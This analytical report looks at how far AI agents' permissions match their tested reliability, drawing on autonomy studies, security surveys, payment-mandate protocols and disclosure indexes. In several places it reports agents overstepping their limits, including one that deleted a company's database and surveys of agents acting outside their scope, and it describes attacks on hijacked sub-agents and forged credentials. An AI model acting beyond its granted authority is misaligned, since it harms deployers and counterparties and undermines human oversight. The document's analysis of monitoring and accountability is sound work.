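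Claude also scored each call for risk and autonomy from 1 to 10, and Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Retrieving and displaying patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy. Trading cryptocurrency autonomously for profit scored 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk. Anthropic treats the scores as comparisons rather than precise measurements. The scores are a reasonable way to find unusual uses among a million calls, but they don't show how often an agent trades badly or displays the wrong patient's records.

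### The deployment-overhang argument

Anthropic concludes that there is a "significant deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. It bases this partly on comparing the length of turns in Claude Code with METR's 50% time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile was about 42 minutes.

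As Anthropic points out, the two measures aren't directly comparable, because METR counts how long the work would take a human, while the 42 minutes is how long Claude ran. If a model does five hours of human work in twenty minutes, it could do more than ten hours of human work in a 42-minute turn. METR's measure also uses tasks that the model fails half the time, which are poor examples of autonomy it can handle.

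Anthropic's other evidence is that the 99.9th-percentile turn grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, which suggests that people were making more use of abilities the models already had. But users may switch to a new model gradually, and Anthropic was improving Claude Code throughout. From mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter while the number of users doubled. Anthropic suspects that the new users were partly responsible, so the measure may depend as much on who is using the product as on what the model can do.

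Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. These figures are stronger evidence because they include outcomes, although Claude itself judged whether the tasks succeeded. However, Anthropic released better models during those months. Staff may have stepped in less because Claude had improved, and the amount of its ability left unused may not have grown.

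Even so, many people probably use agents less than they could, particularly beginners who approve every command. Anthropic has a commercial interest in saying so, since it earns more when agents do more work, but its evidence does suggest this. Turn lengths and approval settings are only weak evidence, though, and a direct test would compare the results of similar tasks done with and without human involvement.

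A particular deployment can have a scope gap even if there is an overhang on average. The overhang compares what an agent can do with what it does, while the scope gap compares what it is allowed to do with what the evidence supports. Suppose the invoice company checks 3,000 small payments against the right answers, finds no mistakes in the agent's own proposals, and still makes a clerk approve each one. It is allowing the agent less than the evidence supports. If the same agent can change suppliers' bank details but has never been tested on that task, the company is also allowing too much. A manager who heard only about the overhang might remove the clerk from both jobs.

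Anthropic also infers the autonomy people grant agents from the autonomy agents exercise, writing that the "latitude granted" lags behind what models can handle. Records of use can't establish this, because they contain only the permissions that an agent used. A log of the PocketOS agent's actions before the day it deleted the database would not have shown that it could. An agent can also have very broad permissions during a very short turn, as in the Claude Code sessions that start with permission checks bypassed.

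The averages are least informative about unusual deployments, which matter most here. Anthropic found few groups of actions that combined high risk with high autonomy, but its privacy rules exclude any group with too few customers or tool calls. A single company that lets an agent change bank details unsupervised might not appear in the data. A deployer that suspects its agent is underused can test it on harder work and widen its permissions if it passes.

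### Success with a person watching

A record of supervised work mixes the agent's reliability with the supervisor's. Suppose the invoice agent gets a share e of invoices wrong, and the clerk catches and corrects a share c of those errors. The payment record then shows this failure rate:

recorded failure rate = e × (1 − c)

The company's 120 clean invoices are consistent with a recorded failure rate of up to about 2.5%. If the runs were scored after the clerk's corrections, the agent's own failure rate could be as high as 25% if the clerk catches nine errors in ten, or 5% if the clerk catches half. The payments alone don't show which is closer, because a poor agent checked by a careful clerk can produce the same record as a good agent checked by a careless one.

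Counting the clerk's interventions would help, but an intervention isn't always a sign of failure. In Anthropic's study, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. In 7%, the user had received enough help to carry on alone, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements. Counting all of these as failures would overestimate the agent's failure rate, while counting every uninterrupted run as a success would underestimate it, because people miss errors. Most of the testers missed a dangerous command when Anthropic showed them one.

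Interventions also change the steps that follow them. If a programmer corrects the agent's plan at the third step, the next fifty steps show how well the agent carries out the corrected plan, and cannot be used to work out how the task would have turned out without the correction.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on tasks that the company's own research staff set for agents. An AI classifier judged whether the agents succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI concludes that agents still need significant human steering to succeed, especially on complex tasks.

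Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of such tasks succeeded and that 55% of the successes involved an intervention. Then 36% of all tasks succeeded without one. The success rate without supervision could be anywhere from 36%, if every intervention was essential, to 80%, if none was. This range assumes that the interventions caused no failures and that the other tasks would have turned out the same without supervision. A company that took 80% as the agent's unsupervised success rate would be using the most favourable figure in that range.

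An uninterrupted task may also be one that nobody watched. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent workdays for every workday of human labour, and more researchers were running four or more agents at once, too many to follow each one closely.

The user's knowledge also affects the results. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task and judged from the transcript whether the session had succeeded. "Verified success" also required hard evidence, such as passing tests.

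Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, while users rated intermediate or higher did so in 28–33%. These rates are low partly because many sessions leave no hard evidence either way. On a looser measure that includes partial success, novices reached 77% and the others 91–92%. Anthropic compared sessions that were similar in type of work and estimated value, but experts may still have chosen tasks that suited the agent better. If expertise itself explains even part of the difference, the success rate depends on both the agent and its user, and an agent working alone would lose the user's contribution.

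Anthropic couldn't see whether anyone later used the code or threw it away. The study also leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. Non-interactive use is probably the closest thing in its records to unsupervised work.

### What companies report about their own agents

Companies could say how well their agents' permissions match what the agents have been shown to do, and several security vendors have surveyed them about permissions, monitoring and incidents. Besides Baron's survey, these include Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) and one by the analyst firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), which its sponsor, Cequence Security, announced in *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* summarises a survey from Delinea, and *AI agent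 permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes one from Illumio. In most of these surveys, companies' answers were reassuring on a general question but less so on a narrower one.

| Sponsor | Respondents | General answer | Narrower answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aembit (survey by the Cloud Security Alliance) | 228 IT and security professionals | 57% are moderately or very confident that agents have clear identities and appropriate access | 22% apply their access rules to agents very consistently |
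| Teleport | 205 infrastructure security leaders | 67% are confident in their AI deployment | 70% give AI more access than a person in the same role |
| Cequence Security (survey by EMA) | 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with 1,000 or more employees | 94% are at least somewhat confident that agents have no more access than they need | 33% apply least privilege |
| Delinea | IT and security leaders, number not given | 99.7% have a formal policy on the data AI can access | 51% check AI's access against policy in real time |
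| Illumio | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | 84% claim visibility into how AI accesses data and systems | 49% can see and audit every action an agent takes |

In the EMA survey, 94% of respondents were confident about their agents' access and 67% didn't apply least privilege, so at least 61% must have been confident without applying it. They weren't necessarily wrong, because an agent with broad permissions might happen to need all of them. According to Cequence, the companies that don't apply least privilege use broad standing permissions, which some review periodically. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the 94% as "at least somewhat confident", which is a weak statement, but Cequence's announcement calls them simply "confident".

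Illumio's 84% and 49% can also both be true, because a company can know in general which systems its agents reach without having a record of every action. But to calculate a failure rate, it needs a complete count of attempts or at least a fair sample, which this general knowledge doesn't provide.

Answers can also differ widely within one survey. Baron reports that 69% of respondents agreed they could trace an agent's actions back to their context or to whoever started them, including 44% who only somewhat agreed. By comparison, 32% could very clearly tell agents' actions from people's, and 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than they need. Some respondents may have been thinking of agents in general rather than their own company's, which would explain why so many were also confident about access.

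Incident figures depend just as much on the question asked. In the EMA survey, 65% of respondents had seen an agent act outside its intended scope, made up of 29% who reported a measurable impact and 36% who had caught a near-miss. In a different survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, only 8% said agents never exceed their intended permissions. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports a Trellix survey in which 95% of companies linked an AI agent or other autonomous system to an insider incident of any severity in the past year. On average, the companies that had incidents attributed 28% of them to AI or autonomous systems and 43% to careless or accidental actions by people.

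These figures are all proportions of companies, so they can't be converted into failure rates for agents. An agent that makes an average of one mistake per 1,000 tasks has a 95% chance of making at least one mistake over 3,000 tasks. A large company with reliable agents could therefore report an incident while a small company with unreliable ones reports none.

Survey respondents may not know the answers. A third of those in Baron's survey were unsure how often their companies replaced agents' credentials. Mascellino reports that 47% of EMA's respondents had no reliable inventory of their agents, and without one they can't know what all their agents are permitted to do. Many respondents are also responsible for the controls they were asked about, which gives them a reason to describe those controls favourably.

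The sponsors have the opposite incentive, because each survey found a shortage of something its sponsor sells. Aembit, Teleport and Delinea sell ways of managing access, Cequence sells protection for applications and agents, and Illumio sells software that limits which systems can connect to each other. The numbers could still be accurate, but sponsors can influence which questions get asked and which answers get publicity. The Cloud Security Alliance states that Aembit paid for the Alliance's survey and helped write the questionnaire, while the Alliance's own analysts interpreted the results. In the same month, the Alliance ran another survey, with 418 respondents, on the same terms for Token Security, which promotes limiting each agent to its purpose.

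The surveys agree that companies express more confidence in their controls than their detailed answers justify, and this is probably true of many large companies. The exact percentages are much weaker evidence. None of these findings measures how often companies had tested an agent on the work they allow it to do, so the surveys are evidence about excess privilege and poor monitoring more than about the scope gap.

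### Teleport's incident rates

Teleport claims a stronger result, that companies with over-privileged AI had an incident rate of 76%, compared with 17% for those whose AI had only the access it needed. Its report calls over-privilege the most predictive factor it found, and recommends least privilege as the change with the highest return. Narrower permissions prevent some incidents, as they would have at PocketOS, so it is plausible that they lower the incident rate. But the survey can't show that narrowing permissions would reduce a company's incidents by a factor of 4.5.

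Teleport's "incidents" evidently include suspected ones. Overall, 35% of respondents confirmed an AI-related incident and another 24% suspected one, a total of 59%. If the over-privileged group is the 70% who give AI more access than a person in the same role, the two incident rates average out at:

0.70 × 76% + 0.30 × 17% ≈ 58%

This is close to the 59% and far from the 35%. It would also mean that the well-controlled group contained about 60 companies, ten or eleven of which had an incident or suspected one. An agent can have more access than a person without having more than its task needs, so the grouping may not identify excess privilege very accurately.

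The same person reported both the permissions and the incidents, at the same time. A company that has had an incident will probably investigate, and may only then discover that its AI had too much access, while a company without one may never check. Incidents would then lead companies to report excess access, even if excess access caused no incidents.

Companies that use more AI have more opportunities both to grant excessive permissions and to have incidents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*, Teleport defined AI in infrastructure broadly, to include agents, chat tools and automated compliance checks. A bank that ran all of these would have more that could go wrong than a retailer that ran one. The incident rates Teleport reported varied widely by industry, and Teleport suggests that financial services had the highest because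 they were further along in adopting AI.

The survey also found an incident rate of 72% among companies confident in their AI deployment and 33% among the rest. Teleport concludes only that confidence doesn't predict safety, yet it treats the similar correlation between permissions and incidents as causal. Confident companies probably have more incidents because they use more AI, and heavier use could also account for part of the difference between the 76% and 17% incident rates. To estimate the effect of permissions, researchers would need to narrow them for some agents and not for similar ones, then count incidents per task in both groups.

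## What a counterparty can observe about an agent

Suppose the invoice company owes one of its suppliers $18,000, and the supplier gets an email from an agent that now handles the account. The supplier wants to know whether the agent will pay the right amount into the right account, and whether a forger could trick it into paying someone else. The company can check its test results, its payment logs and the agent's settings. The supplier can see only its own bank statements and whatever the company, the agent's developer or the agent sends it or publishes.

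Six kinds of signal could reach it:

| Signal | Who the agent is | What it may do | What it has been shown to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified identity | Yes | No | No |
| Delegated credential | Which key the agent holds, and who vouches for it | Yes, for the action in question | No |
| Payment mandate | The same | Yes, for one purchase | No |
| Self-declared capability description | Only as a claim | What the agent offers to do | Only as a claim |
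| Public system card | No | No | Yes, on the developer's own tests |
| Past dealings | Only if the agent identifies itself each time | A little, from what it has already done | Yes, in a small sample |

### Agents that look like people

The supplier may not even know that it is dealing with an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues) records what the developers of 30 widely used agents disclose about them, including how the agents identify themselves. The researchers started with 95 candidates and kept general-purpose agents that can act with little supervision and that a customer can set up without programming. Twelve of the 30 are chat assistants with tools, five operate a web browser or a device, and thirteen are platforms on which companies build agents for business tasks. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents, websites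 and demonstrations, then gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries. They ran no tests of their own, and the entries describe the agents as of 31 December 2025.

The paper found no documented practice, for 21 of the 30 agents, of telling users or third parties by default that they are dealing with an AI. Its introduction makes the stronger claim that most agents don't disclose this, but some of the 21 may do so without documenting it. The business platforms generally leave disclosure to the company that deploys the agent, so the invoice company decides whether to tell the supplier that an agent wrote the email.

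Websites have a similar problem. A browser normally sends each site a user-agent string, a short piece of text that names the software making the request. Seven of the agents have stable strings and published network addresses that a site can check. Six use strings like those of the Chrome browser and connect from home or local addresses, so their requests look like a person's. Amazon threatened Perplexity with legal action because the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser didn't identify itself, and the two companies are now in court.

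Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests. Each signature is a code computed from the request with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed the request and that nobody has altered it since. A supplier that checked these signatures could be confident that a request came from ChatGPT Agent, but the signature alone would not show who had instructed the agent or what it was allowed to do.

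*Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a Decentralized Identity Foundation draft by Bucci, Caballero and Karp, argues that authentication is necessary for authority but not sufficient. It adds that identity is still worth having because nobody can usefully punish an agent, so a counterparty with a complaint has to trace the action back to a person or institution.

### Delegated credentials

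A delegated credential is a signed record that one party has given another permission to act. A current example comes from AP2, a protocol for purchases made by agents, although AP2's *Agent Authorization* notes that the same model could apply more generally. AP2 calls the credential a mandate, and it works like this:

1. The agent drafts a mandate describing what it wants permission to do.
2. A "trusted surface", which is ordinary software with no language model in it, shows the draft to the user.
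3. If the user approves, the trusted surface has the mandate signed and passes it to the agent, which stores it.
4. When the agent tries to act, the other party asks for proof of authority and the agent presents the mandate.
5. The other party checks the signatures, checks that the action falls within the mandate, and returns a signed receipt.

In an open mandate, the user approves limits and leaves the details to the agent. The open mandate in AP2's example covers one pair of limited-edition gold sneakers from one named shop and expires after an hour. It also contains the public key of the agent that may use it. The agent later fills in a particular purchase, signs it with its secret key, and presents the signed purchase with the open mandate. A thief who copied the open mandate couldn't use it without the agent's secret key. The shop's software must refuse if it doesn't recognise one of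 the limits.

Tying the permission to the particular action prevents a known attack. Bucci and colleagues describe a deployed system that signed permissions and requests separately, so an attacker could attach a different request to a valid set of permissions. The operators fixed this by using a single signature to cover both.

A supplier that receives a valid mandate still has to trust whoever vouches for it. In one version of AP2, this is an outside issuer, such as a bank, that guarantees the trusted surface. In the other, it is the company that provides the agent, so the supplier needs a relationship with every such company. Once it trusts that party, the supplier knows that a user authorised the holder of this key to take this kind of action until a stated time, which is much more than it could learn from an email from an unknown address.

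The mandate doesn't reveal the agent's whole authorised scope, however. To protect the user's privacy, AP2 requires the agent to disclose only the parts of a mandate that the other party needs. If a mandate covered ten shops, each shop would see only its own name. A supplier that checked the agent's authority to pay $18,000 would not learn that the agent can also change suppliers' bank details, the permission that should worry it most. The supplier therefore can't work out the scope gap.

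### What a valid signature leaves open

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, set a demanding standard for delegated authority. They assume that an attacker controls everything the agent's model produces, and require that the agent still can't exceed the authority that someone explicitly gave it. From this they derive eight requirements:

- Every permission traces back to a human grant.
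- An agent that delegates to another can narrow the permission but never widen it.
- A credential works only for the agent to which it was issued.
- Credentials expire quickly.
- Keys change automatically.
- Revoking a permission takes effect promptly.
- A tamper-evident log links every privileged action to the permission behind it.
- Software outside the model decides what to allow.

The eight requirements concern whether the agent had permission for each action, not how often it carries out permitted actions correctly, so a system could meet all eight and still pay half its invoices wrongly.

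Dantuluri and Sundi built a small program, called a broker, that checks every action against the agent's credential. They simulated 2,000 cases in which an attacker takes over a sub-agent, meaning an agent to which another agent has passed part of a task. When the sub-agent inherited a broad credential, the attacker could reach all 8,100 actions in the simulated environment. With the broker, the attacker could reach an average of 1.5. The broker also rejected all 200,000 forged credentials they tried. They acknowledge that the size of the reduction depends on the environment they designed, and their employer, VotalAI, sells a product based on the same principles. The more general result is that the attacker's reach depended on the size of the task, not the size of the company's systems.

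The broker's guarantee holds even when an attacker completely controls the agent, so passing the check doesn't help the supplier judge the agent's reliability. An excellent agent, a careless one and a hijacked one all pass as long as their requests stay within their permissions. If the invoice agent misreads the supplier's $18,000 invoice as $1,800, for example, the payment is still well within its limit and every signature is valid.

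A supplier could reasonably give some weight to how carefully a company manages its credentials, since such a company plausibly tests its agents carefully too. But this is a guess about the company's habits, and it becomes less reliable once standard products issue good credentials automatically.

Many agents don't yet offer counterparties even this much. Dantuluri and Sundi examined three toolkits for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and found that none confines delegated authority by default. They found that the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, does so partially. They ran only LangGraph, with a script standing in for the model, and judged the others from their code or specification. None of the three toolkits is presented as an authorisation system, and a developer can add one, so the finding concerns defaults and not what companies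 run.

Counterparties don't always ask for credentials. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study of 7,973 live MCP servers (programs that offer tools to agents) in which more than 40% exposed tools without authentication.

### Payment mandates

Suppose the invoice agent also reorders printer cartridges from the supplier's online shop. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses two mandates for such a purchase. A checkout mandate proves to the shop that the agent may buy these goods, and a payment mandate proves to the companies handling the money that it may pay for them.

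The shop first signs a record of the basket and its prices. Both mandates contain a hash of this record, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the basket. Before completing the sale, the shop checks the signatures and the hash, and confirms that the basket is within any limits the user set. Ordinary software must do these checks, even if the shop uses a language model to talk to customers.

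AP2 has two modes. With a human present, the user sees the exact purchase and approves it, which in the specification's example is one adult Holland Lop rabbit for $150. With no human present, the user has approved only a set of limits, and the agent chooses the purchase and signs for it. The shop can tell which mode applies from whose key signed the final mandate. This is useful, because it shows whether the buyer approved this particular purchase or left it to the agent. A draft from February, IETF's *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (2026), would use the existing OAuth system of access tokens to convey requirements for human oversight as well. (The IETF, or Internet Engineering Task Force, develops internet standards, but anyone can submit a draft and this one is not an adopted standard.)

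AP2 is designed partly to assure merchants that an agent's request reflects what the user wants, without mistakes or hallucinations. With a human present, that assurance is about as reliable as the human's reading of the screen. With no human present, the limits catch a mistake only if it breaks one of them. If the company has approved any cartridges under $500 and the agent orders ones that don't fit the company's printers, the purchase passes every check. Bucci and colleagues treat this as a separate way for authority to fail, in which an instruction is valid, authorised and correctly executed but still goes against what the person intended.

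Users can tolerate more uncertainty about an agent's reliability when its limits are tight. An agent with an hour to buy one kind of sneaker from one shop has few ways to go wrong. The shop may care mainly about whether the buyer agreed to pay. If the buyer disputes the purchase, the mandates and receipts together provide evidence of what each party saw.

"Success" on an AP2 mandate receipt means that the other party accepted the agent's authority. A thousand such receipts would show that the agent made a thousand authorised purchases. They could be mistaken for a track record, but a receipt for the wrong cartridges looks the same as one for the right ones, so they would not show how many of the purchases were right.

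### Self-declared capability descriptions

If the supplier has its own agent to chase unpaid bills, the two agents might communicate through the Agent-to-Agent protocol, A2A. Each agent can publish an Agent Card, a file that other agents read to find out what it does and how to contact it. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, which documents the fields, calls the card a "self-describing manifest".

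A card must include a name, a description, a version number and a list of skills. Each skill has its own name, description and keywords, and can include example requests. The documentation describes skills as behaviours that the agent is "likely to succeed at", which is a claim about reliability. But the card has no standard field for how likely success is, what tests support the claim, or which model the agent uses. The "capabilities" field covers technical features, such as whether the agent can send its reply in pieces as it works.

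If the invoice company published a card, it might list "pay supplier invoices" next to "update supplier bank details". The two entries would have the same format, although the company has 120 test runs for one and none for the other.

The company could add its test results to the description, a linked document or an extension, which the protocol allows. Other companies would probably report theirs differently, if at all. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, points out that the protocol doesn't define what any skill means. Two agents could therefore both list "process invoices" as a skill when one only extracts the totals and the other makes the payments.

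Signatures on cards are optional. Without one, an attacker can copy a trusted agent's card and change only the web address where others send requests. Ghumare recommends that readers verify a card's signature, but distinguishes the integrity of the card from the identity behind it. A valid signature shows that a particular key signed the card and that nobody has altered it since. The reader still has to decide whether to trust the organisation that holds the key, and the signature doesn't verify that organisation's claims about what its agent can do.

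Signatures could also cover better evidence. An independent tester could sign a report on the agent, and the supplier could then check who wrote it. At least one proposal goes some way towards this. IETF's *AAP* (2026), another draft that is not an adopted standard, includes a "Behavioral Attestation Claim", which it describes as a real-time proof of an agent's behavioural state. Going by that description, the claim would cover the agent's current behaviour, and a supplier would still want to know how often the agent had handled similar invoices correctly.

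### Public system cards

A system card is a developer's published account of how it tested a model or agent and what it found. Of the six signals, it is the only one whose purpose is to report test results. Staufer and colleagues found cards specific to the agent for only four systems: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (One of the paper's case studies gives the number as two, but the findings and the discussion both list four.)

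No published results from the developer's own safety tests were found for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about third-party testing was found for 23. Nine agents had published scores on capability benchmarks, often without any safety results. Of the 240 safety fields, eight for each agent, 135 were empty. Platforms for business agents had the highest share of empty fields, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat assistants. An agent that pays invoices is likely to run on a business platform, so its counterparties probably have less safety information than the overall figures suggest.

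The supplier can't tell from an empty field whether the developer never ran a test or ran it and didn't publish the results. Staufer and colleagues write "None found" when they found no public information, and "None" only when they confirmed that something doesn't exist. A developer may have kept its results private, or published them in a language other than English or Mandarin, the two languages the researchers covered. Developers had a chance to fill the gaps, but only 23% responded and only four offered substantive comments. The Index also leaves out evidence about the underlying models, some of which have long system cards. It is a fair measure of what an outsider could find out about these agents at the end of 2025, but it doesn't reliably show how much testing took place.

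A published card might not help the supplier much either. The tests of ChatGPT Agent covered topics such as following usage policies, resisting attempts to bypass its safeguards, fairness, and whether it could help with cyberattacks or weapons. These are sensible checks before a public release, but they don't show whether an agent can match an invoice to a purchase order.

The developer also can't test an agent that its customer hasn't built yet. On HubSpot's Breeze, one of the platforms in the Index, customers build agents from templates and decide which actions need approval, while HubSpot supplies the model. Staufer and colleagues observe that the platform can't anticipate every use and that the customer can't inspect how the model works. HubSpot reports that a security company tried to break into Breeze, but gives neither the method nor the results. Even full results would describe only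 the platform, not the agent a particular customer built on it. If the invoice company used such a platform, only it could test the finished agent on its own invoices.

### Past dealings

The supplier's own experience avoids most of these problems, because it concerns this agent, in live use, paying this supplier's invoices. But the supplier has little of it. After 20 correct payments, the confidence bound on the failure rate, calculated as in the earlier section, is still 13.9%. A supplier that sends one invoice a month would need 20 months of correct payments to reach that bound, almost five years to reach 5%, and almost 25 years to reach 1%.

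Twenty correct payments also do little to distinguish a good agent from a mediocre one. An agent that gets 1% of payments wrong has an 82% chance of making 20 without an error, and an agent that gets 5% wrong has a 36% chance. If the supplier initially thought the two equally likely, a clean record would raise its confidence that it was dealing with the better agent from 50% to only 70%.

The 20 payments might not all come from the same model. Nine of the agents in the Index explicitly let customers choose between models from different companies, and HubSpot's platform selects one automatically. An Agent Card has a version number but no standard field for the model, so even a supplier that reads the card before every payment could miss a change and not know to ask about it. If the invoice company switched models after the fifteenth payment, the supplier would have only five clean payments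 from the new one, too few to rule out a failure rate of 45%. The earlier payments would still be some evidence, because the harness and the company's records may have stayed the same, and the new model may well be better.

The supplier also can't see the conditions under which the agent made the payments. A clerk may have checked all 20, or only the first ten. The supplier notices if its own money is short or late, but not if the agent pays a different supplier twice. And 20 ordinary payments don't show whether a forger could redirect future payments to a new account by writing to the company and claiming to be the supplier.

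Suppliers could learn more by pooling their experience. Twelve suppliers with 20 clean payments each would have 240 between them, which would lower the bound to 1.2% if the payments were independent. But they would have to find each other, include any supplier whose payments had gone wrong, and know that they had all dealt with the same agent. A verified identity would help with the last of these, so it could make evidence of reliability easier to collect, although it is not such evidence itself.

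### Whether people notice a weaker agent

An experiment at Anthropic gives some reason to doubt that people can notice differences in an agent's quality that a count of errors misses, for example from how it negotiates or answers questions. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* describes a week in December 2025 in which 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings. Each person had a budget of $100, and Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to trade before the agents started to negotiate. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal*, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the actual goods.

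Anthropic also secretly varied the models. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace* explains that Anthropic ran four versions of the market, only one of which determined who got what. In two of the four, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model. In the other two, Anthropic randomly assigned each person either Opus 4.5 or the much smaller Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average, and Opus sold identical items for $3.64 more, a noticeable difference when the average deal was worth only about $22.

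Most of the people with the weaker agent seem not to have noticed. The Decoder reports that they had no idea they were losing out, while ForkLog says more cautiously that participants did not always notice the gap. These were employees of an AI company, who presumably know more than most people about how models differ, but they were trading ping-pong balls and had little reason to study the results. None of them could see what the other model would have got for the same item, which made a slightly low price hard to recognise.

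The experiment is only indirect evidence about counterparties, because Anthropic surveyed the people whom the agents represented and the supplier is on the other side of the transaction. Someone who bought from a Haiku agent probably paid a little less, and had even less reason to wonder about its quality. An invoice is also easier to judge than a negotiation because the supplier knows how much it should receive. It would notice a wrong payment, but Project Deal suggests that it might not notice a change in the agent that made wrong payments more likely. A closer test would have people deal with agents with different known failure rates, then estimate how reliable each one was.

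## Why the gap goes undisclosed and who bears the loss

The invoice company could remove much of its supplier's uncertainty by explaining in a two-line email that it has tested its agent on 120 small invoices, with a clerk approving each payment, and has never tested it on changes to bank details. If the company doesn't send such an email, the supplier can't tell why. The company may not know about the gap, may know and gain by keeping quiet, or may have a good reason not to publish the details.

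### Ignorance, advantage and legitimate secrecy

Companies that don't disclose the gap are probably often unaware of it, since many don't have a reliable inventory of their agents. The invoice company has records of its agent's permissions and test results, but one employee may have set the permissions and another run the sandbox test, and they may not have compared the two records.

A company that does know about the gap might expect its agent to save less work if it emailed suppliers honestly about it, because they could insist on a phone call before any change of bank details or ask for a human contact. Written findings can also create legal risk. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's guide for AI developers, warns that audit reports can become roadmaps for regulators and evidence in lawsuits. This gives companies a reason to keep findings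 private, or not to look for them at all. There is little evidence on how often companies knowingly hide a gap.

Some reasons for secrecy are legitimate. Publishing a test built from real invoices would reveal suppliers' prices and account numbers. The instructions and checks that make an agent accurate may also be what a company sells. Companies hold the design and effectiveness of most AI systems as trade secrets, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a bill on AI standards by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In the invoice company's case, the strongest reason is security, because a forger could learn from the two-line email exactly which request to forge.

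These reasons rarely justify complete silence. The company could publish its failure rate on small invoices without naming a supplier, and it could withdraw the untested permission before describing it. It could also show an auditor what it withholds from suppliers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a new law for the largest AI developers, takes this approach. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, if necessary on the developer's premises and without taking copies. A company that refuses even a confidential audit has fewer innocent explanations for its silence, though the cost of the audit is still one.

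### When buyers can't see reliability

The economist George Akerlof explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how hidden quality can damage a market. If buyers of used cars can't tell good ones from bad, they offer a price that reflects the average quality. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average quality falls and buyers offer less.

The same could happen with agents. Suppose bookkeeping firms use agents to pay 1,000 invoices a year for each client. The service would be worth $10,000 a year to a client if every payment were right, and each wrong payment costs the client $200.

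| | Reliable agent | Unreliable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments a year | 1 | 20 |
| Loss to the client | $200 | $4,000 |
| What the service is worth | $9,800 | $6,000 |
| What it costs the firm to provide | $8,500 | $5,000 |

If half the firms have reliable agents and clients can't tell which, a client will pay at most the average value, $7,900. The reliable firms lose $600 per client at that price and leave the market. Clients eventually realise that only unreliable agents remain, and the price falls to $6,000 or less. Reliable firms and their clients would both have been better off trading at $9,000. In this example, the reliable firms can stay only if they make up at least about two-thirds of the market.

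Akerlof's sellers know the quality of their cars, whereas many deployers don't know how reliable their agents are. His argument mostly holds anyway, because a firm that spends an extra $3,500 per client on testing and checking can't recover the money if clients can't see the result. The invoice company's supplier has even less influence than the bookkeeping clients, because it didn't choose the agent and doesn't pay for it.

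### Why silence doesn't give unreliable agents away

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, by contrast, each argued in 1981 that if sellers can prove their quality, good ones will do so and buyers will become suspicious of the rest. Suppose equal numbers of bookkeeping firms have agents that fail 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 2% of the time, and each firm can prove its rate at no cost. If nobody publishes, clients assume the average, 0.9%, so firms in the best two groups gain by publishing. Once they do, the average among the silent firms is 1.5%, so the 1% firms gain by publishing too. Clients can then conclude that any firm still silent has a 2% failure rate.

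This works only if clients can easily verify and compare the claims. A supplier that reads "99.9% accurate" on a company's website usually has no way to verify it. Two companies may also mean different things by the same figure, for example if one counts every late payment as a failure and the other counts only payments to the wrong account.

Proving reliability is also expensive. A reliable bookkeeping firm can gain at most $1,300 a year from each client by proving its quality, because that is the difference between what the service is worth and what it costs. To show a failure rate below 0.1%, the firm needs at least 2,995 checked runs. If each check costs $2, the total is $5,990. To recover that within a year, the firm needs a result that applies to at least five clients' invoices.

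Clients must also believe that a silent firm has something to hide. Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that buyers can't draw this conclusion if the seller may simply not have the information. Suppose half of the firms in each group have never measured their failure rate. Of those that have, only the 2% firms now stay silent. Four in five silent firms are then merely ignorant, and the average failure rate among silent firms is:

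0.8 × 0.9% + 0.2 × 2% = 1.12%

A firm that knows its agent fails 2% of the time can hide that result and pass for one that is slightly worse than average. Hiding bad results becomes safer as more of the other companies don't measure their agents.

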